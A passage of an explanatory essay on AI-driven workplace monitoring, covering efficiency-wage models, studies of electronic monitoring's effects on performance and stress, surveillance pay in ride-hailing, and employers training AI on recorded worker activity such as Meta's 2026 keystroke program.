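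Monitoring is also just one of many possible explanations for the decline in labor's share of income. Grossman and Oberfield's *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* lists technology, trade with China, the market power of large firms and the decline of unions, among others. Askenazy cites a 2011 test by D. Schneider that found no strong support for explanations based purely on technology. Mengano's *Trends in Worker Bargaining Power* (2025) found that bargaining power had moved toward firms in the United States and France, but that technology seemed to have contributed little. None of this rules out a larger effect of monitoring from now on, since most of the decline happened before software could analyze conversations.

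### What better detection can do for workers

Some of what monitoring prevents is waste. Employees who collected airline miles on business trips sometimes chose flights that earned them more miles, and Dickens and colleagues judged that this almost certainly cost employers more than the free trips were worth to the employees. In principle, a firm that stopped the practice could pay its staff the value of the lost miles and still save money. Whether it would pay them would depend on competition for workers.

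Monitoring may also make firms willing to offer jobs they would otherwise avoid. Suppose one firm in the original example is considering a remote worker, while the rest of the labor market stays the same. If the firm would catch a remote shirker only once in four years, it must pay her $39,000 a year, compared with $35,250 for someone in the office. It will hire her only if she is worth at least $3,750 a year more than the office worker. Short jobs also require higher pay, because someone who is about to leave has less to fear from dismissal. For a job that lasts six months on average, the firm would have to pay at a rate of $44,250 a year if it caught shirkers once a year, but only $34,200 if it caught them once a week.

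Better detection benefits the people the firm would not have hired at the higher wage, but a remote worker who already earned 39.00 would lose from it. This helps explain why unemployed people and established employees could reasonably disagree about the same software.

Better detection could also help people without a track record get hired. Employers try to avoid dishonest recruits with references, background checks and psychological tests, which can exclude someone who has never had a chance to prove herself. If software can show within a few weeks how she works, the firm risks less by hiring her. However, the firm may also dismiss her sooner, and the benefit disappears if the software misjudges people who work in unusual ways.

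Accurate monitoring can also let a firm pay directly for effort or results. That should raise output, and capable workers may earn more than they would on a flat wage. But monitoring does not guarantee them any rent, meaning pay above the minimum they would accept, because a firm that can measure effort perfectly needs to pay only enough to compensate them for their effort and match their best alternative.

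### Closer control with a weaker threat

Bowles and Gintis argue that an employer's power comes from the threat to end a relationship that the worker values. By that standard, better detection reduces the employer's power. In the example, being fired costs a worker $5,000 if her employer catches shirkers once a year, but $96 if he catches them once a week. She works just as hard in both cases, because an employer who catches shirkers 52 times as often needs a threat only 1/52 as large.

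The size of the threat still matters for everything the software does not measure. Suppose a manager tells a worker to do him a personal favor that would cost her $1,000. She may well give in if her job is worth $5,000 to her, but she can refuse and leave if it is worth $96. Dickens and colleagues saw the same danger in deposits. An employer could threaten to forfeit a worker's deposit unless she accepted lower pay or worse conditions, even if the money would go to charity when she shirked. Workers with no rent are less exposed to this kind of pressure.

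Skott and Guy describe closer monitoring as a loss of power for workers. They are also right, because they use "power" in a different sense. Stansbury and Summers (2020) similarly define worker power as workers' ability to receive a share of the rents. Workers got that share partly because they could slack off unseen, which forced employers to make honest work worthwhile. When monitoring stops workers from slacking off unseen, the employer has less to threaten them with, but also needs threats less and keeps more of the income.

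In practice, the threat of dismissal may not weaken as much as the example suggests. With monthly detection, the rent falls so far because a dismissed worker finds an equally good job in about nine days. Shapiro and Stiglitz list other losses from dismissal, including moving expenses and the loss of skills that are useful only in one firm. They also assume that a new employer thinks no worse of someone whose last employer fired her. If new employers could see monitoring records from earlier jobs, that assumption would fail, and an employer could have both close control and a powerful threat. Laws on who may share such records could therefore matter as much to workers as laws on how much an employer may record.

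### When AI also makes passable work easier

Workers' own use of AI can hide a lack of effort. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model what happens when AI makes passable work much easier to produce but helps less with careful work. In what they call a good job, the firm pays for high effort, often more than the worker would need to take the job. In a bad job, it accepts low effort and pays just enough to fill the post.

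Suppose a successful piece of work is worth 20 to the firm, which sees only whether the work succeeds. Careful work costs the worker 6 in effort and always succeeds, while minimal work costs 3 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. The worker's outside option is worth 0.5. If the firm pays only for success, it must offer 7.50 to make careful work as attractive as minimal work, because 7.50 − 6 equals 0.6 × 7.50 − 3.

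Now suppose AI cuts the cost of minimal work from 3 to 1, but the cost of careful work only from 6 to 5.5. Minimal work becomes more tempting, so the firm must offer 11.25 to get careful work.

| Arrangement | Pay | Firm's profit | Worker's gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work, no AI | 7.50 | 12.50 | 1.50 |
| Minimal work, no AI | 3.50 | 8.50 | 0.50 |
| Careful work, with AI | 11.25 | 8.75 | 5.75 |
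| Minimal work, with AI | 1.50 | 10.50 | 0.50 |
| Careful work, with AI and effort the firm can verify | 6.00 | 14.00 | 0.50 |

Once AI arrives, the firm switches from offering the good job to offering the bad one. Both sides end up worse off, even though AI makes every kind of work easier. The firm would prefer to keep AI out but may be unable to. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40 percent of firms had bought official AI subscriptions, while employees at more than 90 percent were using personal AI tools for work.

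In the last row of the table, the employer has a new reason to monitor. Software that could verify effort would be worth up to 3.50 per worker to this firm, and workers would go back to working carefully. The worker would get none of the gain, because 0.50 is also what she would have outside the job.

She does much better once her outside option is worth more than 2.25. Filling the bad job then costs the firm so much that it offers the good one instead, even without monitoring, and she gains 5.75. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, more generous unemployment benefits raise wages but reduce employment, whereas here they can preserve good jobs that firms would otherwise abandon. The reverse can also happen across a whole labor market. If good jobs become less profitable, firms advertise fewer of them, workers' outside options get worse, and more firms switch to bad jobs. Fahn and colleagues find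 that total employment can also fall under some conditions.

These results depend on AI helping more with minimal work than with careful work. Fahn and colleagues base this on studies published between 2023 and 2025, and it may no longer hold for better models. If AI had cut the cost of careful work to 3 in the example, the firm would need to pay only 5 for it. The firm would then keep the good job, with a profit of 15 and a gain of 2 for the worker.

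## What studies of monitored workplaces have found

Employers usually buy monitoring software hoping that people will work harder. Researchers have mostly found little change in average performance and slightly more stress. But monitoring has raised output considerably in some workplaces, and in others it has made good workers perform worse.

### How many employers monitor

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* provides the first representative figures across countries on algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, tracks, scores or disciplines workers. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool. Seven of these counted as monitoring, and they covered finished tasks, working time, speed, location, fatigue, health and safety, and the content or tone of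 conversations, calls and emails. The last column of the table comes from *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

| Share of managers whose firm uses | Any of the 15 tools | Monitoring tools | Evaluation tools | Tools that monitor conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% | 55% |
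| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 79% | 67% | 35% | 6% |
| Japan | 40% | 32% | 11% | 8% |

The totals are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes software that records when people start work, even if nobody analyzes the records, and many of the tools use no AI. The American answers are also suspiciously uniform, which may mean some managers said yes too readily.

Tools that monitor conversations most closely resemble the AI described in earlier sections, and American managers reported them about nine times as often as managers in the four European countries. European workers report this kind of monitoring more often than European managers do. According to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, 12 percent of workers in the European Union say their employer monitors their calls or emails. That survey covered more countries than the OECD's, and digital monitoring is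 most common in parts of central and eastern Europe that the OECD did not survey.

Owl Labs, which sells equipment for hybrid work, surveyed 2,014 full-time employees in Britain in 2026, and 59 percent believed their employer used monitoring technology. Business Quarter's *AI workloads intensify pressure across hybrid workplaces* (2026) lists what they thought it recorded: logging in and out (32 percent), attendance at meetings (22 percent), screen or mouse movement (17 percent) and keyboard activity (15 percent). Employees could only report monitoring they knew about or suspected.

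All four of those measures count activity. A mouse tracker records movement, but not whether the person was solving a customer's problem or shopping. Employers can try to judge that with software that analyzes messages or calls. Surveys often count both kinds of tool as monitoring, so a high total is weak evidence that many employers use AI to interpret what people say.

Two reports from October 2026 describe the newer tools but don't estimate how many workers they affect. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, discusses *Bossware Comes to California*, by a coalition of research and labor organizations. *Bossware Comes to California* draws on the experience of 25 workers in industries including health care, warehousing, software and cleaning. It names dozens of products and covers cameras, microphones, GPS trackers, wearable devices and software, including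 tools that try to detect emotions. The coalition concluded that such tools are widespread, but 25 accounts can show only that they are used in many kinds of work.

The Australian report, from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, uses a similarly wide definition, from keystroke tracking to devices that read brain activity. Information Age's *AI 'supercharging' surveillance of Australian workers* (2026) recounts some of the report's evidence from unions. Employees at one warehouse with a productivity tracker reportedly had panic attacks before work. A young woman whose employer required her to stay on Zoom all day quit without having another job.

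The British government believes that workplace monitoring has increased, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Workplace monitoring technologies*. It probably has, but none of these surveys shows how fast, because none reports answers to the same question over several years.

### Average effects on performance and stress

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples totaling more than 23,000 people. The samples came from laboratory experiments and from workplaces such as call centers, offices and police patrols. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance and 0.11 with stress, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

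A correlation of 0.11 is small but not trivial. If half the workers in a study were monitored, the typical monitored worker would be more stressed than about 59 percent of the unmonitored workers, compared with 50 percent if there were no correlation. *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) reports almost the same estimates for performance and stress, as well as slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly more misbehavior at work. The two analyses probably share many studies, so they are not fully independent.

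In a 2025 review, the psychologist König again found little sign that electronic monitoring improves performance. He also cited growing evidence that even police body cameras make no significant long-term difference to how officers or the public behave. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* quotes him as saying that monitoring "isn't going to matter as much as employers assume". He thinks people try harder for a while and then get used to being watched.

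An average effect near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. It can also hide benefits if employers monitor their weakest workers most, because those workers would look no better than the rest even after improving. The second problem mainly affects studies that compare existing workplaces, and is less of a concern in experiments where monitoring is assigned at random.

The result also doesn't contradict the wage model in the previous section, in which better detection lets a firm pay less for the same effort. A study that measures only performance would make monitoring look like a failure in that case, even though the owners benefit from lower wages.

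The evidence on stress is more consistent. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring tended to raise stress whether it was subtle or obvious, occasional or invasive. California Labor Lab's *The impacts of electronic monitoring on worker mental health* describes nonstop tracking as strongly linked to poor mental health. In a 2024 study of more than 3,500 Canadian workers, also described in Scientific American, those who believed their employer was watching them reported more pressure and less autonomy. But workers already under pressure may also be quicker to notice monitoring.

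### Where monitoring raised output or reduced theft

In Kenya, the driver of a commuter minibus typically pays the owner a fixed sum for the day and keeps the remaining fares. The driver can earn more by driving hard, but the owner pays for the repairs. For *Monitoring in Small Firms*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) put tracking devices in 255 minibuses and gave about half the owners, chosen at random, an app showing where the vehicle went and how the driver treated it.

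Owners with the app lowered the daily payment they asked of their drivers. The drivers worked longer and did less damage to the buses, and the owners' profits rose by just over a tenth. An owner who can see how a driver treats the bus can offer him better terms in return for driving gently. Before the app, owners had no reason to offer those terms, because a driver could have accepted them without changing how he drove.

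Monitoring also raised revenue at American restaurants. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 restaurants whose owners installed software that searched sales records for signs of theft by staff. The thefts it prevented were worth little, but revenue rose by about 7 percent, or nearly $3,000 a week per restaurant, mostly because existing staff changed how they worked. Once stealing became risky, they may have tried to earn larger tips by selling more food and drink. The restaurants adopted the software at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at those that had it with changes at those that did not yet have it. The adoption dates were not random, however, and some owners may have made other improvements at the same time.

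A third study directly tested whether call center employees cheat when they expect to get away with it. Callers raised money by phone and earned more if they reported more pledges, and the company called some donors back to check. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, varied how closely the company appeared to be checking. Many callers made more false claims when checking seemed lax, as the deterrence formula in the first section predicts, but many others did not change their behavior. The callers' behavior depended partly on how well they thought the employer treated them, which the formula leaves out.

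### When control makes people do less

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested how people react to a sign of distrust. One student, the agent, received 120 points and chose how many to pass to another student, the principal, who received two points for each one passed. Before the agent chose, the principal could either set a minimum or let the agent pass any amount.

On average, agents gave more when the principal left them free than when the principal set a minimum. A selfish agent would have given nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have set the minimum.

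| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when free | Average given when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

When the principal imposed a minimum of 10, agents held back an average of 5.5 points. Transfers were doubled, so the principal lost 11 points on average. The lowest minimum, 5, did the most harm because it offended the generous agents and got very little out of the selfish ones. A minimum of 20 got enough from the selfish agents to make up most of the loss.

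Later experiments suggest that these costs are real but often smaller. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner's *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012) repeated the test several times and found that agents did react against control, but usually not strongly enough to make it a bad choice for the principal. The game also tests a compulsory minimum, not surveillance, and lasts only a few minutes. A worker who depends on her job may resent control but still do what her employer wants.

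Truck drivers in Liberia showed a similar split under real monitoring. In *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation*, De Rochambeau (2017) gave trucking firms GPS trackers for randomly chosen vehicles. Tracking helped with drivers who had little motivation of their own but discouraged those who had already been working hard. Managers seemed to understand this, because when they could choose, they tended to put the trackers on drivers who had been performing worse. Software that costs a dollar a year per worker removes the need to choose, but a firm that monitors everyone may lose some of the effort that motivated workers were giving without it.

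### Truck computers and who owned the trucks

Monitoring can change more than how hard people work. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, American trucking firms began installing on-board computers that recorded how drivers drove. George Baker and Thomas Hubbard used the spread of these computers to study why some drivers owned their trucks while others drove company-owned trucks.

A driver who speeds saves time but wears out the engine and burns more fuel. If he owns the truck, he pays for both, so he has good reason to drive carefully. But ownership also gives him more bargaining power with the company that arranges the loads, because he can hold out for better ones or take his truck and work for someone else. A company that could not see how he drove had to accept this bargaining to get careful driving.

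The computers gave companies another way to get careful driving. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), Baker and Hubbard compared parts of the industry where the computers had spread at different rates between 1987 and 1992. Where more trucks had computers, fewer drivers owned their trucks, and the pattern was stronger on long hauls, where unobserved speeding had been a bigger problem. The comparison was not an experiment, and firms already moving toward company-owned fleets may have been more inclined to buy the computers. Still, the results match the theory's prediction about which trucks would move from driver to company ownership.

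Drivers who became employees no longer had to buy a truck or pay for its repairs, and some surely preferred that. But they also lost an outside option, because they could no longer leave with the main piece of equipment they needed to earn a living. A study of driving performance alone would not have shown this loss.

The type of computer also mattered. Baker and Hubbard's *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003) compared simple recorders, which mainly showed how a driver had behaved, with advanced systems that also told dispatchers where each truck was. Simple recorders encouraged manufacturers and shops to haul goods with their own drivers, while the advanced systems favored specialist trucking firms, which could use the locations to find a load for the return trip. Hubbard's *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (2003) estimated that by 1997 advanced computers had raised capacity use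 by 13 percent in the trucks that had them. At least part of that gain came from better dispatching, which does not require anyone to work harder.

### Why the results differ

*Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) models three effects of monitoring that these studies often mix together. Monitoring makes the threat of dismissal more credible, which raises effort. It makes work less pleasant for people who dislike being controlled, which lowers effort. It also gives managers information that can help them organize work and train people. The outcome in each workplace depends on what the tool measures, what managers do with the data and how workers regard the firm.

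#### Whether the tool measures the work that matters

People often improve what the employer measures at the expense of what it doesn't. According to Scientific American, a 2020 study found that truck drivers under electronic monitoring broke the limits on daily driving hours less often but crashed more. They may have hurried because they could no longer work an extra hour.

For *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder (2016) hired students to identify euro coins and checked some of their work for mistakes. Checking improved accuracy only when the penalties were harsh. It also made the students much less punctual, whatever the penalty. The checks didn't cover punctuality, so the students were probably retaliating for being distrusted.

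Close observation can also stop people from experimenting. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) found that workers at a large phone factory in China hid faster methods from their managers, because deviating from the official procedure could get them into trouble. When he had curtains put up around some production lines, those lines became 10 to 15 percent more productive.

Simple tools work best when they record something close to what the employer wants. Monitoring minibuses and tills comes close to this, since wear on the vehicle and missing cash are real losses to the owner. Keystrokes are a poor measure of work in almost any office job, and Ravid mentions people who occasionally tap the keyboard while reading a book at lunch.

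#### What the employer does with the data

Teachers in rural India came to work more often when cameras recorded their attendance and the record determined their pay. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) compared schools where teachers photographed themselves with their pupils at the start and end of each day with schools that carried on as usual. Absence was 21 percent in the schools with cameras and 42 percent in the others, and pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. The researchers attributed the improvement mainly to the pay.

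A similar program for nurses failed when officials stopped enforcing it. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, describe how nurses in the same part of India had to stamp the time at their clinics and had their pay cut if they were often absent. Attendance improved at first. Then the local health administration began granting more and more exemptions, so nurses no longer lost pay for being absent, even though the machines still recorded when they came in. After 16 months, the monitored nurses came to work no more often than unmonitored nurses.

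Many companies never use the data they collect to penalize or reward workers. König says firms often collect data because the technology is there, and "end up with terabytes of data on a drive somewhere". This may explain much of the zero average. AI could change that by making the data easy to query, but a manager would still have to act on the answers.

Data can also help managers train people. But Belloc and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Adhvaryu and others in which the gains from monitoring performance could fade where skills decline quickly and managers cannot invest in training.

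#### Whether workers trust the employer

A 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, found that top performers' productivity fell by nearly 20 percent when they were allowed to switch off the monitoring software without being told why. It did not fall when they were told that they had earned the freedom through their good work. Scientific American reports that the researchers thought money might be better spent on good managers than on monitoring software.

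Ravid and colleagues likewise found that workers who understood how and why their firm monitored them considered the monitoring fairer and were more satisfied with their jobs. The purpose of monitoring seems to matter too. An Australian mining company reported that headbands that track brainwaves had nearly eliminated accidents caused by fatigue. The headbands are among the most intrusive forms of workplace monitoring, but the workers had an obvious interest in preventing accidents.

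Workers' trust in their employers is often low to begin with. *Make Work Pay*, from the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, cites a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect. More than 70 percent had "no confidence" in how employers involved them in decisions about technology. Union members who answer such a survey may be more critical than other workers.

Belloc and colleagues studied more than 21,000 European workplaces and found that those with elected employee representatives were more likely to use data analytics to monitor performance. The pattern held when they compared workplaces just above and just below the sizes at which the law gives staff a right to representatives, which makes a coincidence less likely. Workers may object less to monitoring when someone they elected can limit how managers use the data. In workplaces with representatives where many jobs involved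 unfamiliar problems, monitoring was also associated with more new ways of working, though Belloc and colleagues call that result exploratory.

The OECD has tested consultation in a laboratory experiment. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) found that workers, managers and employee representatives could agree on a design they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve workers' jobs. The experiment measured what participants expected, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen once the software was running.

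### Software that understands what people say

Almost all of this evidence concerns tools that count, time or locate things. The two meta-analyses appeared in 2022, before employers could cheaply have a language model read every message, and the field experiments tested trackers, cameras, time stamps and callbacks. This research is good evidence of how people react to being watched, but it is little help in predicting what happens when software can judge the quality of their work.

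*The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the few trials of software that interpreted speech. At a financial technology company, AI analyzed employees' calls with customers and produced advice on how to improve. Employees who received this advice performed about 13 percent better than those who received feedback from human managers. But telling employees that their feedback came from AI reduced performance by about 5 percent, and the drop was smaller among those who had been at the company longer.

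The trial used AI to coach people, so it cannot show how they would respond if the same scores decided who was dismissed. Its results also give employers an incentive to hide the software from the people it assesses. 82 percent of British employees in the Owl Labs survey thought the law should require employers to disclose monitoring tools.

Better interpretation could remove one of the main reasons monitoring disappoints. Measuring the length of calls rewards call center staff for getting rid of customers, but a call center could instead assess whether the customer's problem was solved. However, employers may go on measuring whatever is easiest to define. Burger King has announced a chatbot called Patty, built into employees' headsets, that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you. Although the chatbot can process speech, it checks for words that cashiers can say without being any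 kinder to the customer.

Staff may also find it harder to accept a judgment about quality than a count, because they cannot easily check the judgment. Managers already report similar concerns. In the OECD survey, 27 percent of those using algorithmic management tools said they could not follow the logic of the tools' decisions, and 28 percent said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong.

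In a convincing trial, researchers would assign AI scoring to some teams at random, tell those teams how the firm would use the scores, and run the trial long enough for the novelty to wear off. They would also need to track pay and resignations.

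## How employers use recorded work to set pay, copy skills and spot organizing

An employer can gain from recording work even if nobody shirks. It can use the records to find out the lowest pay each worker would accept, train software to do part of the job, and identify who is trying to start a union. In each case the employer learns something workers could once keep to themselves when bargaining.

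### Pay set for each worker

Suppose three people would accept a job for 15, 18 and 22, because their other options differ, and each would produce work worth 25. An employer who can't tell them apart has to offer everyone the same wage.

| Pay offered | Workers hired | Output | Employer's profit | Workers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to everyone | 1 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| 18 to everyone | 2 | 50 | 14 | 3 |
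| 22 to everyone | 3 | 75 | 9 | 11 |
| 15, 18 and 22 | 3 | 75 | 20 | 0 |

The employer's best single wage is 18, which pays the first worker 3 more than the 15 they would have accepted. If the employer learns what each person would accept, it can pay each of them exactly that and hire all three. Output rises by half, and profit rises by 6 to 20. Half of the extra profit comes from paying the first worker less, and the other half comes from hiring the third. None of the three workers is then better off for having the job.

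The employer needs good estimates to do this. If it offers 17 to the person who wants 18, she refuses and it loses a profit of 7, whereas offering her 19 costs it only 1 more than necessary. An employer with rough estimates should therefore pay a little more than it thinks each worker would accept, and workers keep some of their rent until the estimates improve.

Veena Dubal, a law professor who studied ride-hailing drivers, called setting each worker's pay from detailed data about their behavior "algorithmic wage discrimination." It is also known as surveillance pay. A policy brief she co-wrote, Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, also applies the term to bonuses and penalties based on measured performance. These can reward a capable worker, but pay based on the least a person would accept is worse for those who need the job most.

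The brief describes Nicole, who drove for Lyft on Saturdays until she had earned the $200 she needed for her mortgage. Within two months her earnings for the day had dropped by as much as $50, and over the next year they dropped by another $50, so she started working Sundays too. Lyft could infer her target from the fact that she always stopped at $200, and once she added Sundays, it could infer that she would work more for less. But her earnings would also have fallen if Lyft had recruited more drivers, so her story doesn't show whether Lyft used what it knew about her to lower her pay.

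### What the studies of Uber pay show

The largest study, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024, using records the drivers obtained from Uber under data protection law. Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20 percent and later 25 percent. In 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

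In the following year, drivers' average hourly pay after inflation fell 14 percent, from £22.20 to £19.06, counting the time they spent waiting for work. Without waiting time, it fell only 3 percent, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits, which Uber doesn't pay for. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

Uber's average share of a fare stayed at 25 percent, but its share was larger on expensive trips, which can raise its income. If Uber keeps 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its average share is still 25 percent, but it keeps £17 out of £50, or 34 percent. Binns and colleagues calculated that what Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70.

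Uber rejected the study. "We do not recognise the figures in this report," a spokesperson told TaxiPoint, adding that British drivers had taken home over £1 billion in three months. According to GPA's *[UK] Uber drivers' earnings cut after changes to 'dynamic pricing' algorithm*, the company also said it guaranteed every driver at least the national living wage. Neither reply addresses how pay per hour changed. The study is limited because the drivers volunteered their data and may have been unhappier than most. Binns and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new pricing from changes in demand or in the number of drivers.

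These findings also don't establish that Uber sets each driver's pay at the lowest amount that driver will accept, and one result counts against it. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as distance, duration and time of day. Models trained on earlier years predicted 2023 pay badly, so drivers' experience of which trips paid well had become much less useful. But models trained and tested on data from 2023 or 2024 explained 86 to 89 percent of the variation in pay, about as much as in the years before. If Uber were paying drivers very differently for similar trips, those models should have done worse. The unexplained variation could still include smaller differences between drivers, and an app can also favor some drivers through the trips it offers them.

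An American study by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School makes a stronger claim on narrower evidence. It examined what happened after Uber introduced a similar system in the United States in 2022. According to Hospitality Today's *How Uber's algorithm decides what you'll pay*, Uber's share of fares rose from about 32 percent to over 42 percent, and the system let the company identify drivers who would accept less. But the paper focused on 24,532 trips by a single driver, according to The Guardian. One driver's records can show that Uber kept more of his fares, but not that it offered him less than it would have offered someone else.

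Comparisons between drivers would be better evidence. In a California experiment cited by Equitable Growth, drivers found that Uber and Lyft offered different drivers different pay for the same work. An interviewee in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) says workers on delivery and ride-hailing apps in India often complain that newcomers get more orders and better pay than experienced workers. A company would do this if it had learned that its experienced workers would stay anyway, but also if it were short of workers and paying to attract new ones.

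Surveillance pay may be spreading to ordinary jobs. Dubal and her co-author reviewed 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers and judged 20 highly likely to enable surveillance pay. Five of the 20 made products for customer service and four for health care. Sixteen linked their products directly to payroll or personnel systems. The researchers based their judgment on what the products can do and did not observe anyone's pay, so a hospital could buy such a system and still pay its nurses on a fixed scale.

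### Copying what experienced workers know

A company normally has to keep employing a worker to use her expertise. If it records how its best customer service agents calm angry callers, it can train an AI system to advise new agents or answer calls itself. The company owns that system and keeps it when the agents leave.

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) tested what workers do when they realize that employers can train AI on recordings of their work. The researchers showed 1,039 full-time American workers one of two short videos about AI at work. Both explained that AI could do tasks such as handling customers and filing expense reports, but only one explained that employers could train it on recordings of staff.

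The researchers then asked about five ways of sharing knowledge, including documenting work in detail and accepting more monitoring. On average, workers who had seen the ordinary video were unwilling to share in 12.8 percent of cases, compared with 17.2 percent for those who had learned about training, which is about a third higher. Those who had learned about training were also somewhat more likely to say they would slow down, do worse work or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

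People who say they would withhold knowledge might not do so if it meant losing money. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a later version of the study that offered 971 people a $10 bonus for the right to train AI on their survey answers. Of those who had learned from a video how AI could use such data, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. Those who refused gave up real money, and many of the participants earn income from surveys. However, refusing a website is easier than refusing an employer, and the choice came soon after the video had put the danger in people's minds.

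### Who should own the records

Cullen and colleagues also built a model in which what workers reveal in one period trains an AI for the next. Suppose a worker produces output worth 100 per period and can bargain for half of what the employer would lose without her. With no AI, she earns 50. If workers' records can train an AI that would produce 60 in her place, losing her would cost the employer only 40, so she earns 20. Her pay falls by 30 even though she still produces 100 and the AI does none of the work.

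Workers who expect this have a reason to hide what they know. In the model's extreme case, where workers lose nothing by hiding knowledge, they contribute nothing in the first period. The employer then has no output and no AI, and both sides end up worse off than if the technology didn't exist. An employer could therefore benefit from promising not to train AI on its workers' records, if they believed the promise.

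Giving each worker the right to sell or withhold her own records was the most popular proposed solution. The draft reports support for it as roughly 70 percent in the text and 64 percent in a chart, compared with 46 percent for collective ownership. Individual ownership removes the reason to hide knowledge, but it may not protect anyone's pay. The table shows pay in the second period if all three workers share everything they know and one worker's records are enough to train the AI.

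| Who controls the records | Pay if the AI would produce 60 | Pay if the AI would produce 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because recording is banned | 50 | 50 |
| The employer | 20 | 0 |
| Each worker separately | 20 | 0 |
| All workers together | 50 | 60 |

A worker who refuses to sell her records gains nothing, because the employer can train an equally good AI on her colleagues' records. Each sale weakens the other workers' position. If the workers bargain as a group and talks fail, the employer loses all the workers and all their records, so the workers keep their half of the output. If the AI is better than they are, they also get half of the improvement.

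An individual right to withhold records is worth more when workers know different things. If each worker's records accounted for a third of the AI's output of 60, a worker who withheld hers would reduce that output to 40 and could earn 30 instead of 20. An expert whose knowledge no one else has would earn even more.

The case for collective ownership depends on workers being able to act together. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that highly skilled workers might want a larger share, and that employers have a claim to records made with their equipment. In the model, the employer has no other source of AI. A company that can buy a system trained on another firm's staff has less to fear from its own workers refusing, even if all of them do. Workers may then need to bargain across an industry, as American screen actors did in 2023, when their union won a contract that bars studios from using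 film recordings to train AI avatars without consent.

In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) propose intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. If Cullen and colleagues are right, this protection will do little for workers with common skills unless they can exercise their rights collectively.

### Meta's recording plan

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its American employees' computers to train AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. The software recorded keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements and took occasional screenshots, according to eWeek's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements for AI Training* (2026). Meta told staff in an internal memo that they could improve its models "simply by doing their daily work". Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, wrote in another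 memo that he expected agents to "primarily do the work" and staff to guide and check them, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

At first, Meta employees could not opt out of the recording. They objected that the software could capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that it would help Meta replace them. In June, after more than 1,500 employees signed a petition, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) also quotes Meta's assurance that the data was "not used for any other purpose".

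Later that month Meta suspended the program, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. It was still suspended in September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, and Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if the program returned. The company has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

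The protest won concessions, but the security failure stopped the recording. Optional participation may also protect employees less than it seems to, because Meta wanted examples of ordinary actions, such as choosing from dropdown menus, which almost any employee can supply. This is close to the case in the model where one worker's refusal makes no difference.

### Spotting a union early

Workers who want to bargain together first have to find one another. An American union generally needs signatures from 30 percent of a group of workers before it can ask for an election, so organizers often build support quietly. An employer who finds out early has more time to campaign against the union and may be able to identify the few people the effort depends on.

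The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects organizing by most private-sector workers. Employers may argue against a union and observe what workers do openly at work. They may not fire people for organizing, and the board that enforces the act generally treats spying on union activity as illegal. The act does not cover independent contractors, and Uber and Lyft classify their American drivers as contractors.

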